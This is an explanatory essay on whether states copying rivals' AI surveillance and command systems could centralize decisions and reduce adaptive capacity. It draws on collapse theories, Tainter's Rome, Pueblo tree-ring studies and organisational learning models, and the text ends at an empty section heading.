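# Can competitive emulation push states toward AI-enabled centralization that reduces adaptive capacity?

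## What the question asks and how adaptive capacity is defined

Competitive emulation is the copying of a rival's institutions, technology or displays to avoid falling behind it. Governments now buy and build artificial intelligence (AI) partly with their rivals in mind, and two of its uses, surveillance and military command, directly affect how a state makes decisions. Surveillance software analyses data about a population from cameras, phones and official records. Command software sorts reports from the field and proposes or selects actions. If the systems that governments copy from one another move decisions towards the capital or the headquarters, a whole group of competing states might become stronger and faster for a time while growing worse at changing course.

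That worry bundles together four claims, and each could be true or false whatever the fate of the others:

1. Rival states copy one another's AI systems.
2. The systems they copy move decisions to the centre.
3. That move lowers the state's ability to adapt.
4. Rivalry stops any one state from reversing the move, even after its leaders see the cost.

The full argument needs all four claims to be true. If each has a 70 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the whole argument has about a 24 per cent chance. It also matters which claim fails. If governments centralise for domestic reasons, with little attention to rivals, the damage could still happen, but agreements between rivals would do nothing to prevent it. If governments centralise by copying one another but any of them can reverse course at will, the result is a damaging mistake that someone eventually corrects. If central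 control preserves or improves the ability to adapt, rivalry is spreading something useful, and there is less need for a counterweight such as polycentric governance, in which many independent decision centres work under shared rules.

### Adaptive capacity, resilience and robustness

Adaptive capacity is the ability of a state or society to notice that conditions have changed, try new responses and drop those that fail. The *Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, defines it more loosely as any ability to adjust to damage, seize opportunities or respond to consequences. The narrower definition is more useful for judging governments because it separates noticing, trying and dropping, and a government may do one without another, as when a ministry launches dozens of pilot schemes and never closes any.

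Resilience is the ability to absorb a shock and keep or recover essential functions. In *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems*, Walker, Holling and colleagues (2004) reject the common practice of judging resilience by how quickly a system bounces back, because speed does not show how much more the system could take or how close it is to a threshold beyond which recovery becomes very hard. They add that resilience is not always good, since a bad arrangement can be resilient too. Their example of a useful break is south-eastern Zimbabwe, where decades of cattle ranching had degraded the land. A more resilient ranching system would have survived the severe drought of the early 1980s, but the drought instead pushed ranchers to take down their fences, remove the livestock and run the land together as wildlife conservancies.

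Robustness, a term from engineering, means maintaining performance despite disturbances or uncertainty about the design. *A Framework to Analyze the Robustness of Social-ecological Systems* (Anderies, Janssen and Ostrom, 2004) explains that a robust system typically performs less well in ordinary times than one tuned for peak output, but loses less performance when disturbed. The paper also describes how a society can persist by using up one fishery or forest and moving on to the next, which is a sign of low adaptive capacity with respect to the resource it used up.

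A hypothetical case shows how adaptive capacity differs from resilience and robustness. Suppose an agriculture ministry can introduce a single high-yielding wheat in every province within one season. Harvests exceed the neighbours' and the army is well fed. Then a new fungus attacks that variety. Two years of stored grain would make the state resilient for at least that long. Planting a tougher wheat with a smaller yield would have made it robust. Adaptive capacity depends on whether a district official who sees the fungus can report it without risking his post, whether any farmer still grows the older varieties, and whether the ministry will give up its own programme. A state can have full granaries and still lack all three. The chain of command that spread the wheat so quickly is a real strength, but it is also why no other variety is left to plant.

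### What moves to the centre

Centralization is the movement of information, decisions or resources from many bodies to one, and any of the three can be centralized without the others. *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (Tainter, 1988) lists less control by elites, less information passing between centre and periphery, and less redistribution of resources as separate signs that a society is collapsing.

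A national weather service can pool readings from every station in the country and still leave each mayor to decide whether to evacuate. A government can also centralize decisions without having the relevant information, as when officials in the capital set harvest quotas for districts whose soils they know nothing about. A treasury may collect nearly all the taxes and return much of the revenue to towns to spend as they like.

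The distinction matters for the claim that copied AI moves decisions to the centre. Surveillance systems clearly concentrate information among fewer officials, but that alone does not show that those officials now make more of the decisions. They may be tempted to, because a superior who can watch a local decision as it happens can also overrule it, but evidence is needed to show whether they do.

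### Exploring and exploiting

The most useful account of why a more tightly run organisation might adapt worse comes from the organisation theorist James March. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes exploration, the search for new methods through experiment and risk, from exploitation, the refinement and efficient use of methods already known. An organisation needs both, but they compete for the same money and attention. Exploitation tends to win because its rewards arrive sooner, with more certainty, and closer to the people who did the work. The better an organisation gets at a method, the more it gains by using that method again, so competence in an inferior method can keep it from adopting a superior one that nobody has practised. March concluded that ordinary learning can be effective in the short run but self-destructive in the long run.

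March built a small simulation to show how. Reality consists of 30 yes-or-no facts. Fifty people each hold a belief, or no opinion, on every fact, and the organisation has an official view, which he calls its code. Nobody observes reality directly. In each period, people move towards the official view at a rate that represents how hard the organisation socialises its members. The official view moves towards the beliefs of members who are right more often than it is. Over time everyone comes to agree, and learning then stops, even if the shared beliefs are false.

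Averaged over 80 runs, fast socialisation produced agreement sooner but left the organisation with less knowledge. When people conform quickly, the dissenters whose beliefs could have improved the official view disappear. The best results by a wide margin came when the official view was updated quickly from members' beliefs and members were slow to adopt it. The analogy to government is loose, but the rough equivalent is a state that pools what its localities know and lets them go on thinking differently.

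March then let reality change, giving each fact a 2 per cent chance of flipping in each period. With a fixed membership, the organisation's knowledge rose to a moderate level and then decayed until it was no better than chance. Replacing a tenth of the members in each period with newcomers who held random beliefs prevented the decay. The newcomers knew less, on average, than the people they replaced, but they helped because their beliefs were different. March noted that an organisation would lose much of this benefit if it recruited people who already agreed with the official view, which is relevant to rulers who promote people for loyalty.

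The model shows a way central direction could damage adaptation, but it cannot show that this has happened to any real government. It leaves out ministries, budgets and enemies, and it varies conformity, which a centralised state may or may not impose.

A second model in the same paper covers competition, treating each organisation's result as a random draw with an average and a spread. Against a single rival, raising the average always improves the odds of winning, and the spread makes no difference. As rivals multiply, the chance of coming first depends increasingly on the spread, which favours bold, uneven performers. A wide spread is dangerous for a competitor that mainly wants to avoid coming last. March applied this to the computers of his day. He thought that in many situations better data and analysis would increase the reliability of decisions faster than their average quality, which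 lowers the risk of finishing last and may also lower the chance of finishing first. He said the same of one coordinated effort compared with several independent projects.

If that is right, a government that mainly fears falling behind has good reason to copy a rival's proven system rather than try its own experiment. Copying would then be prudent for each state individually, even if the group ends up with fewer ideas to draw on.

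### What counts as a collapse

People who argue about over-centralised states often cite the collapse of ancient societies. Tainter, who attributes collapse to diminishing returns on complexity, defines it as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity, meaning the specialised roles, administrative levels and controls that a society maintains. The society must have been at that level, or developing towards it, for more than one or two generations, which excludes the short-lived Carolingian Empire. The loss must also happen within a few decades, and Tainter classes anything slower or milder as decline.

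Other scholars define collapse differently, as Middleton (2012) shows in *Nothing Lasts Forever*, a review of the field. Jared Diamond's popular definition includes a drastic fall in population. George Cowgill would not call it collapse when an empire splits into smaller states that work perfectly well, though many others would. Middleton argues that political units collapse but civilisations mostly do not. The western Roman Empire ended as a state in the fifth century, but the new elites who took over its territory adopted part of its culture. The Classic Maya states and the palaces of Late Bronze Age Greece also fell, but neither people vanished.

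Not everyone regretted these collapses. In the Río Verde Valley of Oaxaca, Mexico, archaeologists have found signs that commoners helped bring down the old order, rejecting some of the elite's goods and practices and putting its sacred spaces to new uses. Some specialists think the end of the Greek palaces left a more equal society with lighter burdens. *Navigating polycrisis*, a study of how past societies responded to environmental stress, raises the possibility that such collapses were powerful adaptations.

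This correction can go too far. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins objects that describing Rome's "transformation" leaves out decline and crisis, and Middleton grants that a word like "transition" may hide real horrors. The most systematic evidence comes from *The human experience of social transformation* (Hegmon and Peeples 2018), which compared 18 upheavals in the US Southwest and the North Atlantic. Specialists scored each case on seven kinds of human security, including food, health and personal safety. Major transformations generally made life worse, though strong local communities seemed to reduce the harm. The scores rest on expert judgement and the cases come from only two regions, so the result may not apply to large bureaucratic empires. It is still enough to reject the view that ordinary people usually gained. Sharratt (2023), a review of work on the aftermath of collapse in the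 Americas, finds that the evidence refutes stories of apocalypse, but also that too much emphasis on continuity hides how varied the aftermaths were.

So a fallen regime is weak evidence of a failed society. The people may have lived on under other rulers, sometimes on better terms and often after years of misery. A regime's survival also proves little about how its society fared. In modern countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), resilient state institutions do not always mean a resilient population, and neither democracy nor autocracy as such has a clear-cut effect on resilience. Studying only famous collapses is also misleading because it leaves out the societies that survived. *Critical perspectives on historical collapse* covers 12 societies under stress. Seven went through severe transformation, and five came through by environmental, political or cultural means.

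### A smaller claim that is easier to test

Losing adaptive capacity is less severe than collapse. A rich state in stable times could lose much of it and still survive for generations. Claims about lost capacity are also easier to test than claims about collapse, because collapses are rare and scholars dispute which events qualify, whereas slow or clumsy responses can be observed in ordinary years.

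*Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) measures the condition of prehistoric societies before they broke down. It uses tree rings in old building timber to count how many trees people in the US Southwest felled each year over eight centuries. A system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from each disturbance, so each year becomes more like the one before. The researchers found this similarity rising before four of the five transformations in the record, and put the probability of such a run of rises by chance at 0.0038. Bad years for maize could not explain the transformations, because many equally bad years had passed without one. Tree-felling is, however, an indirect measure of how a society is faring.

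Scheffer and colleagues also considered whether people had become less responsive, repeating last year's habits regardless of the weather. They found little sign of this. In most periods, building followed growing conditions more closely as time went on, although only one of those correlations was statistically significant. Resilience therefore seems to have fallen without any visible loss of responsiveness, which is a good reason to measure the two separately.

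For a present-day state, the measures of adaptive capacity would be how many weeks pass between the first local report of a problem and a change of policy, how many different responses the provinces try in the meantime, and how long a failed programme keeps receiving money.

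## Collapse explained by tightly coupled systems

Some explanations for collapse focus on how tightly the parts of a society are connected. The best known is from the archaeologist Kent Flannery's *The Cultural Evolution of Civilizations* (1972). Flannery mainly wanted to explain how states arise. He doubted that a single "prime mover" such as irrigation, warfare or population growth could explain this, and argued that many different stresses set off the same few changes in how people govern a society. Some of those changes, taken too far, also make the society fragile, so the paper bears on the claim that central control reduces adaptive capacity.

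Flannery pictured a society as a set of working parts, such as households, temples and canals, under several levels of control. In his account, two long processes turn a simple society into a state. In segregation, the parts multiply and specialise. In centralization, the links between the parts and the highest level of control tighten. The archaeologists Michael Shanks and Christopher Tilley, who reject the theory, summarise its mechanisms in *Social Evolution and Societal Change*. Promotion moves an office up to a higher level, where it takes on wider duties. For instance, a war leader appointed by several villages for one campaign might stay on as their king. In linearization, higher controls bypass lower ones and take over their work. Flannery's example was the Valley of Oaxaca in Mexico, where a national water company took over water management from local people.

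Flannery borrowed a list of ways in which such controls go wrong from the anthropologist Roy Rappaport. Usurpation occurs when one part of a society puts its own purposes above those of the whole, as when an army runs a country for the army's benefit. Meddling occurs when a high official directly controls something that a lower one normally handles. A ministry that takes over a canal because the village has stopped repairing it has linearized. If it then starts setting the opening hours of a sluice that already works well, it is meddling. Flannery also described Marcial López, who exploited the *mayordomo* system, in which villagers take turns sponsoring a saint's festival, to grab the land in his region.

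The last item on the list is hypercoherence, which is coupling so tight that a disturbance in one part spreads to all the others. Flannery compared it to an old-fashioned string of Christmas-tree lights, in which one dead bulb puts out the rest.

### How bypassing local controls removes the buffers

A buffer is anything that absorbs a disturbance before it reaches the next part of a system, such as a grain store, a few days' delay, or a person with the authority to act on the spot. Suppose ten villages along a river each have their own canal, grain store and water judge. When a landslide blocks one canal, that village's judge rations the water and opens the store. The village has a poor harvest, but the other nine are barely affected.

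Now suppose two villages let their canals silt up, and a ministry takes over water for the whole valley. At first this helps, because the ministry's engineers clear the canals. But the judges have lost the authority to change the flow, so a village with a blocked canal must wait for an order from the capital. The ministry then draws up a single timetable for all ten villages, which makes each canal's flow depend on the other nine. Since the ministry also promises grain in bad years, the villages stop filling their stores. When the next landslide comes, the ministry diverts water from nine villages to help the tenth, the timetable fails everywhere, and no village has grain in store. If the judges have forgotten how to ration, the ministry must take over rationing too, and a centralization spiral begins.

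The villages in this story became coupled through the ministry, although nobody linked them directly and each step had a sensible reason.

Herbert Simon described the opposite arrangement in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), ten years before Flannery. In what he called a nearly decomposable system, the components within each part are strongly connected, but the parts are only weakly connected to each other. His example was a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. Temperatures even out within a room in hours but take days to even out across the building, so in the short run each room behaves almost independently of the others.

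Simon also told a story about two watchmakers who are often interrupted by customers. Each watch has 1,000 parts. One man assembles a watch in a single run, and it falls to pieces whenever he puts it down unfinished. The other makes stable units of ten parts and joins them together. If each added part carries a 1 per cent chance of an interruption, the first man completes about one attempt in 23,000. The second completes nine units in ten, and when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on.

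The ten villages with their own judges are nearly decomposable. Their weak connections are valuable because a village that loses its harvest can still buy grain from a neighbour.

A competent ministry can reduce the villages' average loss while making it far more likely that they all fail together. Suppose that each of the ten villages independently loses its harvest one year in ten. On average one village fails every year, but all ten fail together only once in ten billion years. Now suppose that a well-informed ministry runs all ten and makes a ruinous mistake only one year in twenty. The average loss halves, but every failure hits all ten villages at once. There is also a 60 per cent chance that the ministry makes no such mistake in its first ten years, and during those years its record looks excellent. Real villages share the same weather, so their failures are never fully independent,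 and the ministry adds less risk of total failure than this example suggests.

### Does the theory explain anything?

Archaeologists have long doubted whether systems vocabulary does more than redescribe events. Watanabe (2015), in *General Systems Theory in Archaeology*, collects the main complaints. There were almost as many definitions of "system" as researchers using the word. The archaeologist James Hill thought concepts such as "chiefdom" and "state" might never be measurable. Robert Wenke complained that Flannery's earlier study of how ancient Mexicans got their food contained little new data and mostly restated old data in systems language.

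Hypercoherence is open to the same complaint. A historian who already knows that an empire fell can always conclude that its parts were too closely linked. In its defence, systems thinking helped researchers decide what to look for. Fred Plog credited Flannery's food study with adding detail about how people lived, and Watanabe credits the approach with spreading flow charts, simulations and better sampling in archaeology. Researchers could at least measure linearization wherever records survive, for example as the share of a district's canal repairs that needed approval from above.

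Shanks and Tilley object more fundamentally that a theory about how feedback keeps a system in balance explains why things stay the same. Archaeologists who used it therefore tended to explain change by outside causes, such as population growth or a change in the environment. Flannery was a partial exception, because he allowed stress to come from "internal pathologies". But Shanks and Tilley argue that the word "pathology" reveals the problem, since it implies that harmony is a society's normal, healthy state and conflict is an illness.

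They also argue that people have needs and goals but social systems do not, which is the hardest criticism to answer. The term "linearization" describes what happened to Oaxaca's water, but not who wanted the change, who resisted it or who profited. Describing the festival as malfunctioning likewise leaves out that López was acquiring land. The omission is serious for anyone hoping to reverse centralization, because an official who benefits from a tight coupling will defend it.

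Later researchers gave a better account of change. Redman and Kinzig's *Resilience of Past Landscapes* (2003) presents resilience theory as an attempt to explain where change comes from, especially change that transforms a system. The two quantitative studies that follow belong to that tradition.

### Warning signs in Pueblo timber

The study of tree felling among the Pueblo societies of the US Southwest, by Scheffer and colleagues, includes a small model in which slow change inside a society produces a sudden break:

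A(t) = tanh(P + c × A(t−1) + random shock)

Here A(t) is the average attitude in year t, running from −1, when everyone is content, to +1, when everyone wants change. P is how serious people think their problems are, and c is the pressure to agree with one's neighbours. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. When the pressure to agree is strong, growing problems at first change opinion very little, because each discontented person is surrounded by contented ones. Past a certain threshold, opinion flips. This sudden change counters the criticism that systems theory can explain only stability, and the model also represents people's opinions, though crudely. It includes no king or ministry, so in principle conformity alone can bring a society to a tipping point.

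Researchers call the slow recovery near such a threshold critical slowing down. They detect it through autocorrelation, the correlation between each year's value and the previous year's. Suppose a bad harvest causes villagers to fell 100 fewer trees than usual. If a fifth of the shortfall carries over each year, 4 trees of it remain after two years, but if four-fifths carries over, 64 remain after two years and 11 after ten. In the second case, new shocks arrive before the old ones have faded, so the fluctuations also grow. With an autocorrelation of r, the variance of the series is 1/(1 − r²) times the variance of the shocks, or about 1.04 times when r is 0.2 and 2.8 times when r is 0.8.

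To look for this pattern, the researchers removed the long-term trend from each period of building and calculated the autocorrelation in a moving window, usually 60 years long. They compared the rise in each period with the rises in 1,000 randomised versions of the same series. The rises before four of the five transformations were very unlikely to be due to chance, and they still appeared when the researchers changed the window length and the amount of smoothing. The swings in tree felling also grew.

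The one exception is awkward because it is the most dramatic of the five events and the one that most resembles a collapse in the popular sense. The warning sign was missing before the entire remaining farming population left the Four Corners region in the late thirteenth century. Building had dropped abruptly in 1217 and stayed unusually low for about a decade, after which the indicators moved erratically. A severe climatic downturn accompanied the final departure. Scheffer and colleagues conclude that outside pressures mattered more this time, but allow that the series may be too short to show a trend.

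Tree felling is also a poor measure of public opinion. People may cut fewer trees because they feel unsafe, or simply because they have enough houses. The researchers reply that insecurity and unrest would affect building in one way or another. Every period they examined also ended in a transformation, so the record includes no society in which instability rose and no transformation followed. Without such cases, it is impossible to tell how often the signal gives a false alarm.

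Scheffer and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including the need to farm more distant fields as villages grew, the depletion of nearby resources, and increases in inequality and violence. People may also have delayed leaving because they had invested so much in their buildings and rituals. Earlier researchers they cite interpreted the building cycles as alternating phases of exploration and exploitation, the two activities in March's model of organisations. The slowing down appeared in the exploitation phases, when life seemed to be going well. This could be consistent with Flannery's theory, but also with most other theories in which success leads to problems.

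### Do states become more fragile with age?

In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) used survival analysis to estimate how the risk of a state ending changed with its age, across 324 premodern states. An earlier study of 42 empires had found that this risk was constant, so an empire aged 20 was as likely to end in the next year as one aged 200. In the larger sample, the risk rose steeply for about the first two centuries and then levelled off.

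A person's risk of death doubles every six or seven years, according to *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, Washington State University's press release about the study. The risk for states, by contrast, stops rising, so a few last far longer than the rest.

The researchers list environmental damage, inequality, extractive institutions and growing complexity as possible reasons for the early rise. Tainter emphasises complexity in his theory of diminishing returns. But neither this study nor the Pueblo one measures how centralised decision-making was, so they can't show that more centralised societies were more fragile than others of the same age.

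Other mechanisms can produce a lifespan of about two centuries. In the computer simulation in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, states that form after an earlier breakdown last only about 200 years because they start with large populations. They soon run out of opportunities for their elites, and the resulting pressure causes them to collapse.

The dates in the data are a more immediate worry. Kemp (2024) built the study's database, described in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, from existing histories that share no definition of when a state begins or ends. An "end" in the database may be the collapse of every major institution, Rome's change from republic to empire, or a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. After such a coup, the tax offices and granaries might carry on much as before. As Curry (2024) notes in *States have a shelf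 life of about 200 years*, Crusaders partitioned Constantinople in 1204 and the Turks took it in 1453. Choosing one date over the other as the end of the Byzantine state changes its lifespan by 249 years.

As a partial remedy, Kemp recorded both the earliest and latest credible dates, marked dynastic changes, and left out 30 doubtful cases, including the Maya. He calls the database provisional and wants a later version to separate real collapses from changes in the elite.

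Short-lived states may also be missing altogether. A state that lasted ten years leaves little for archaeologists to find, and historians may call it a revolt. The compilers of Seshat, a second database used in the study, mostly sampled history at hundred-year intervals, so a state that rose and fell between two samples could easily drop out. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, worked out what this would do to the figures. He assumed that states face a constant risk of ending, s, and that their chance of entering the record grows with their lifespan, t, at a rate p. The number of recorded states with each lifespan is then proportional to:

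exp(−s × t) × (1 − exp(−p × t))

The first factor falls with t and the second rises, so the product has a peak, as the real data do. On Kemp's database, this model fitted almost as well as the ageing model, with a negligible gap of about 1.1 points on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing models. On Seshat, the ageing model did slightly better. Wand says he did not set out to refute the ageing result, and he acknowledges that Scheffer and colleagues had warned of a bias against poorly documented states. Still, the evidence that states age is weak if states that never age would leave nearly the same record.

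### Populations with more practice at recovering

A third study found that resilience increased where disturbances were frequent. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, collected radiocarbon dates spanning 30,000 years from 16 regions. They used the number of dates from each period as a rough index of human activity and identified 154 downturns in which activity fell below the expected growth. The typical downturn lasted about a century. For each downturn, they measured how far activity fell and how much of the loss people had recovered by its end.

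Where downturns were more frequent, they were shallower and recoveries were fuller. Frequency explained 46 per cent of the variation in depth and 29 per cent of the variation in recovery. Farmers and herders went through more downturns than other groups. The researchers suggest that this repeated exposure made them hardier. They speculate that downturns taught people about their land and strengthened the networks through which neighbours shared knowledge.

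This is compatible with the idea that states weaken with age, because a population can outlive many states. It also suggests a drawback of linearization that Flannery's list leaves out. A government that relieves every small shortage may leave its districts with no experience of managing one. Riris and colleagues did not test this possibility, and their method does not separate the effects of political complexity from those of other features of a society.

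Their measure of frequency is also flawed. They divided each downturn's position in the region's sequence by the downturn's length, so shorter downturns count as more frequent. Activity also has less time to fall in a short downturn, so some of the link between frequency and shallow falls may come from this calculation.

A direct test of Flannery's theory would require records of who controlled each district's water. Researchers could then compare districts that faced the same drought, some of which had lost control of their water to a central agency. If the theory is right, shortages would have stayed local where local officials controlled the water and spread where the agency did. If the centrally run districts recovered just as quickly because the agency could send them water or grain from elsewhere, the theory would be wrong about the case it was designed to explain.

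## Collapse explained by diminishing returns to complexity

Flannery traced a society's fragility to the links between its parts, while the anthropologist Joseph Tainter traced it to the resources those parts consume. Each new office, law or garrison may be a sensible answer to a real problem, but the danger comes from the total they consume. His explanation therefore does not depend on bungling or meddling officials.

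Tainter, in *Excerpts from the Collapse of Complex Societies*, a selection from his 1988 book, rests the argument on four premises:

1. Human societies are organisations for solving problems.
2. They need energy, such as food, fuel and labour, to keep going.
3. Greater complexity costs more per person.
4. Spending on complexity as a way to solve problems often reaches a point of declining marginal returns.

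A marginal return is the extra benefit from one more unit of spending. Suppose a kingdom's first ten tax inspectors each recover 100 sacks of grain a year, and the next ten recover only 30 each because the easy frauds are gone. If each inspector costs 40 sacks a year to keep, the kingdom loses grain on the second ten, even though the average recovered per inspector is still 65 sacks.

Returns fall because people first try the solutions that take the fewest resources. *Social complexity and sustainability* (Tainter, 2006) gives several examples. In northern Greece, farmers who worked about 200 hours a year on each hectare got about 15 times more per hour than those who worked 2,000 hours. A 1924 Soviet study found that each of the first two years of schooling raised a worker's skills by 14.5 per cent, the third by 8 per cent, and each of the next three by 4 or 5 per cent.

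His best-known modern example is weaker. He divides American life expectancy by the share of national income spent on health, and finds that this index fell by nearly 60 per cent between 1930 and 1982. But the index measures an average return, and it falls when the share doubles unless people also live at least twice as long.

### From falling returns to collapse

A society can live with falling returns for a long time, but Tainter argues that they make it vulnerable in two ways. First, routine costs absorb more of its income, so it stops building reserves and must pay for its response to a major drought or invasion out of its ordinary budget. Even if it survives, it is poorer when the next crisis comes. Second, taxpayers notice that they are paying more for the same roads and protection. Some districts try to break away, and many people stop caring whether the state survives.

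Tainter therefore rejects the view that complex societies collapse because they fail to adapt. He argues that when complexity takes more resources than it is worth, shedding it is a rational way to economize, and much of the population may benefit. That may be true of the peasants, but if adaptive capacity includes abandoning responses that no longer work, the government in his account lacks it, because other people have to abandon those responses instead.

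Tainter's theory is about complexity, which is different from centralization. A state could become simpler by centralizing, for example by abolishing provincial offices, or more complex by adding layers of local government. So even if the theory is right, it doesn't follow that central control makes a state worse at adapting.

### The Western Roman Empire

Conquest was very profitable for Rome at first. According to Tainter, from the middle of the third century BC, treasure from defeated states covered the cost of further wars, and the Roman people paid little or nothing. But Rome could seize a country's savings only once, and then had to garrison and govern it for centuries. By the reign of Augustus, the most profitable conquests were over. Later conquests, such as Britain and Dacia (roughly modern Romania), probably never paid for themselves.

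From then on the government relied mainly on taxes from each year's harvest, which covered ordinary expenses but not emergencies. Antoninus Pius left a surplus of 675 million denarii when he died in 161. His successor, Marcus Aurelius, faced long wars against Germanic tribes and a plague that lasted about 15 years. He spent the surplus, auctioned imperial valuables, raised new taxes and reduced the silver in the coinage.

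Tainter's clearest evidence of the strain is the falling silver content of the denarius, the coin used to pay the army. The silver content averaged 91.8 per cent under Nero, who began the debasement in 64, 76.2 per cent under Marcus Aurelius and 58.3 per cent under Septimius Severus, who died in 211. By the 260s, the coin that was supposed to be worth two denarii contained less than 5 per cent silver. A measure of wheat that cost half a denarius in the second century had an official price of 100 denarii in 301.

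Soldiers' pay rose from 300 denarii a year under Domitian to 400 under Septimius Severus and 750 by 235. Part of that increase was only nominal, because the 400 denarii contained about 14 per cent less silver than Domitian's 300 if the coins weighed the same. The size of the army is better evidence of rising costs, since it grew from just over 300,000 men before 235 to about 650,000 by the end of the fourth century.

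Between 235 and 284 the Roman Empire nearly fell apart under invasions and civil wars. Diocletian and Constantine rescued it by making the government larger and more specialised. Diocletian divided supreme power among four rulers, each with his own court, which made the government more complex but in one respect less centralized. He also split the provinces into smaller ones. The bureaucracy may have doubled in size. The state also bound the sons of soldiers and civil servants, and many tenant farmers, to their fathers' work.

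Tax rules then spread each local failure to the neighbours. Landowners owed tax on their land whether or not anyone farmed it. If an owner fled, officials could transfer the debt to other landowners or the town, or even make one village pay for another. Suppose ten equal farms share a tax bill and two are abandoned. The other eight now owe a quarter more each, which may drive a third family off its land. This is an example of the tight coupling Flannery called hypercoherence. In some provinces, people had abandoned between a third and a half of the arable land by the 370s.

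Rome also lost popular support. In 378, miners in the Balkans joined the Visigoths en masse, and some people in Gaul welcomed the invaders. The government came to rely almost entirely on Germanic troops, who deposed the last western emperor in 476 after the government failed to pay them and refused them land. Tainter argues that the kingdoms that followed resisted later invaders more successfully and at lower cost.

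### What historians dispute

Many historians of the late empire attribute its collapse to its neighbours instead. *Barbarigenesis and the collapse of complex societies* (Jones, 2021) collects their objections. Peter Heather finds no evidence that the empire would have ended in the fifth century without the arrival of large armed groups. Kyle Harper argues that the fall of the western empire caused the decline, not the other way round.

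Archaeological evidence gives some support to those who doubt that taxes ruined the Roman countryside. Rural settlement in the West thinned out in some areas in the third century, partly recovered in the fourth and collapsed in the fifth. Britain and southern Gaul, which suffered less from invasion in the third and fourth centuries, were largely unharmed in that period. If taxes were ruining the countryside, those provinces should have emptied too.

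Jones uses a simple game to explain how poorer neighbours could win. Each of two players divides its resources between producing wealth and fighting over the combined product, and each receives a share in proportion to its fighting effort. If one has 10 units and the other has 5, each does best by putting 3.75 into fighting, and each ends up with an income of 3.75. The richer player ends up with no more income than the poorer one because it gives up more production when it fights. On this account, a rich society can lose even if complexity does not yield poor returns.

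Tainter replies that Rome had survived worse invasions when it was smaller and poorer. It withstood military disasters in the war against Hannibal, and in the late third century it defeated invasions larger than those that overwhelmed it in the early fifth. Jones replies, in effect, that living next to a rich empire had made Rome's neighbours more numerous and probably better organised.

The two accounts are closer than they seem. Groups such as the Vandals had perhaps 20,000 to 25,000 fighting men, yet they took provinces with millions of inhabitants, which would have been very hard if many of those inhabitants had been willing to fight for Rome. Jones accepts that high taxes and bureaucracy undermined support for the empire, but denies that they crippled its economy. So Tainter's claim that people withdrew their support holds up better than his claim that the economy was exhausted.

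North Africa could help settle the matter because it passed from Roman rule to the Vandals and back. Tainter states that it grew richer under the Vandals and declined when the emperor Justinian reconquered it and restored imperial taxes. Jones reports a sharp decline when the Vandals arrived. The two accounts contradict each other, and Tainter's, if correct, would be strong evidence that the empire had come to cost more than it was worth.

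Ross (1993), in *Look upon my works, ye mighty, and despair*, doubts that the Western Roman Empire collapsed in Tainter's sense, which requires an abrupt fall. Ross attributes much of the picture of sudden desolation to writers who had reasons to exaggerate it. Monks, for example, liked to describe their monasteries as founded in a wilderness, partly because an empty site strengthened their claim to the land. Tainter himself notes that the Germanic kings at first kept roughly the same civil administration and that the Senate continued to meet in Italy, though he adds that these remnants soon disappeared.

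Tainter's account of the Maya has a different problem. He argues that the lowland Maya were putting resources into warfare, monuments and intensive farming without becoming better fed, so collapse was a logical adjustment. But the region also lost much of its population, which is hard to see as a benefit. He answers that the loss may not have coincided with the collapse, that people may have moved elsewhere, and that cutting back can make sense in the short term but turn out badly later. All of this is possible, but the case does little to support his theory if the theory would fit whether collapse killed many people or relieved them of a burden.

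### A model of administrators and labourers

Because the historical evidence is disputed, some researchers have tested whether Tainter's premises would produce a collapse in principle. In *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018) modelled a society as a chain of energy stocks, similar to a food chain, and used the size of a stock called "bureaucracy" to represent complexity. Some of the declines in the model were fast enough to count as collapses.

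Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2024), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, gave administrators something useful to do. Their society has 400 members, each of whom could stand for a family line. Any two members have a 2 per cent chance of being linked, so each has about eight contacts. Everyone starts as a labourer. Output in each period is:

E = R × (N_L^a + c × N_C^b)

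R is the available resource, which a random shock reduces in each period, usually by a little and occasionally by a lot. N_C is the number of coordinated labourers, meaning those linked to at least one administrator, and N_L is the number of other labourers. The exponents a and b are both 0.75, so each extra worker in a group adds less than the one before. The factor c is 1.05, which makes coordinated labour slightly more productive.

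Whenever output falls below 1 unit per member, the society promotes its best-connected coordinated labourer to administrator. The first administrator is the best-connected of all labourers. Administrators produce nothing, and in the basic version they never return to labouring.

If N_A is the number of administrators, N the total membership and ρ the link density, the number of coordinated labourers is approximately:

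N_C = (N − N_A) × (1 − (1 − ρ)^N_A)

The term (1 − ρ)^N_A is the chance that a labourer has no link to any administrator. With 400 members and a density of 0.02, the two equations give these results for a period without a shock:

| Administrators | Coordinated labourers | Other labourers | Output per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 400 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 126 | 254 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 260 | 40 | 0.94 |
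| 200 | 196 | 4 | 0.64 |

The first 20 administrators coordinate 126 labourers, but the next 80 add only 134. By the time there are 200, nearly every remaining labourer already has an administrator, so appointing another just removes a worker.

Once there are slightly more than 80 administrators, output is below 1 even without a shock. Every period then counts as an emergency, and the society responds each time by appointing another administrator, which lowers output further. This continues until no workers are left.

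Schunck and colleagues then let members change roles at random. Collapse became very unlikely once each member's chance of switching was at least 1/N per period, or an average of one switch per period in a society of 400. The society makes at most one emergency appointment per period, so when almost everyone is an administrator, a switching rate above 1/N returns more people to work on average than the emergency rule removes. Only a rare series of large shocks can then cause collapse.

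With a 2 per cent chance of switching, the society still survived after 5,000 periods, but slightly more than half its members were administrators and output was about 0.5 per member. That is half of what the society needed, and half of what 400 labourers would have produced with no administration. The society that was heading for collapse did better than this in its early years.

### How much the model shows

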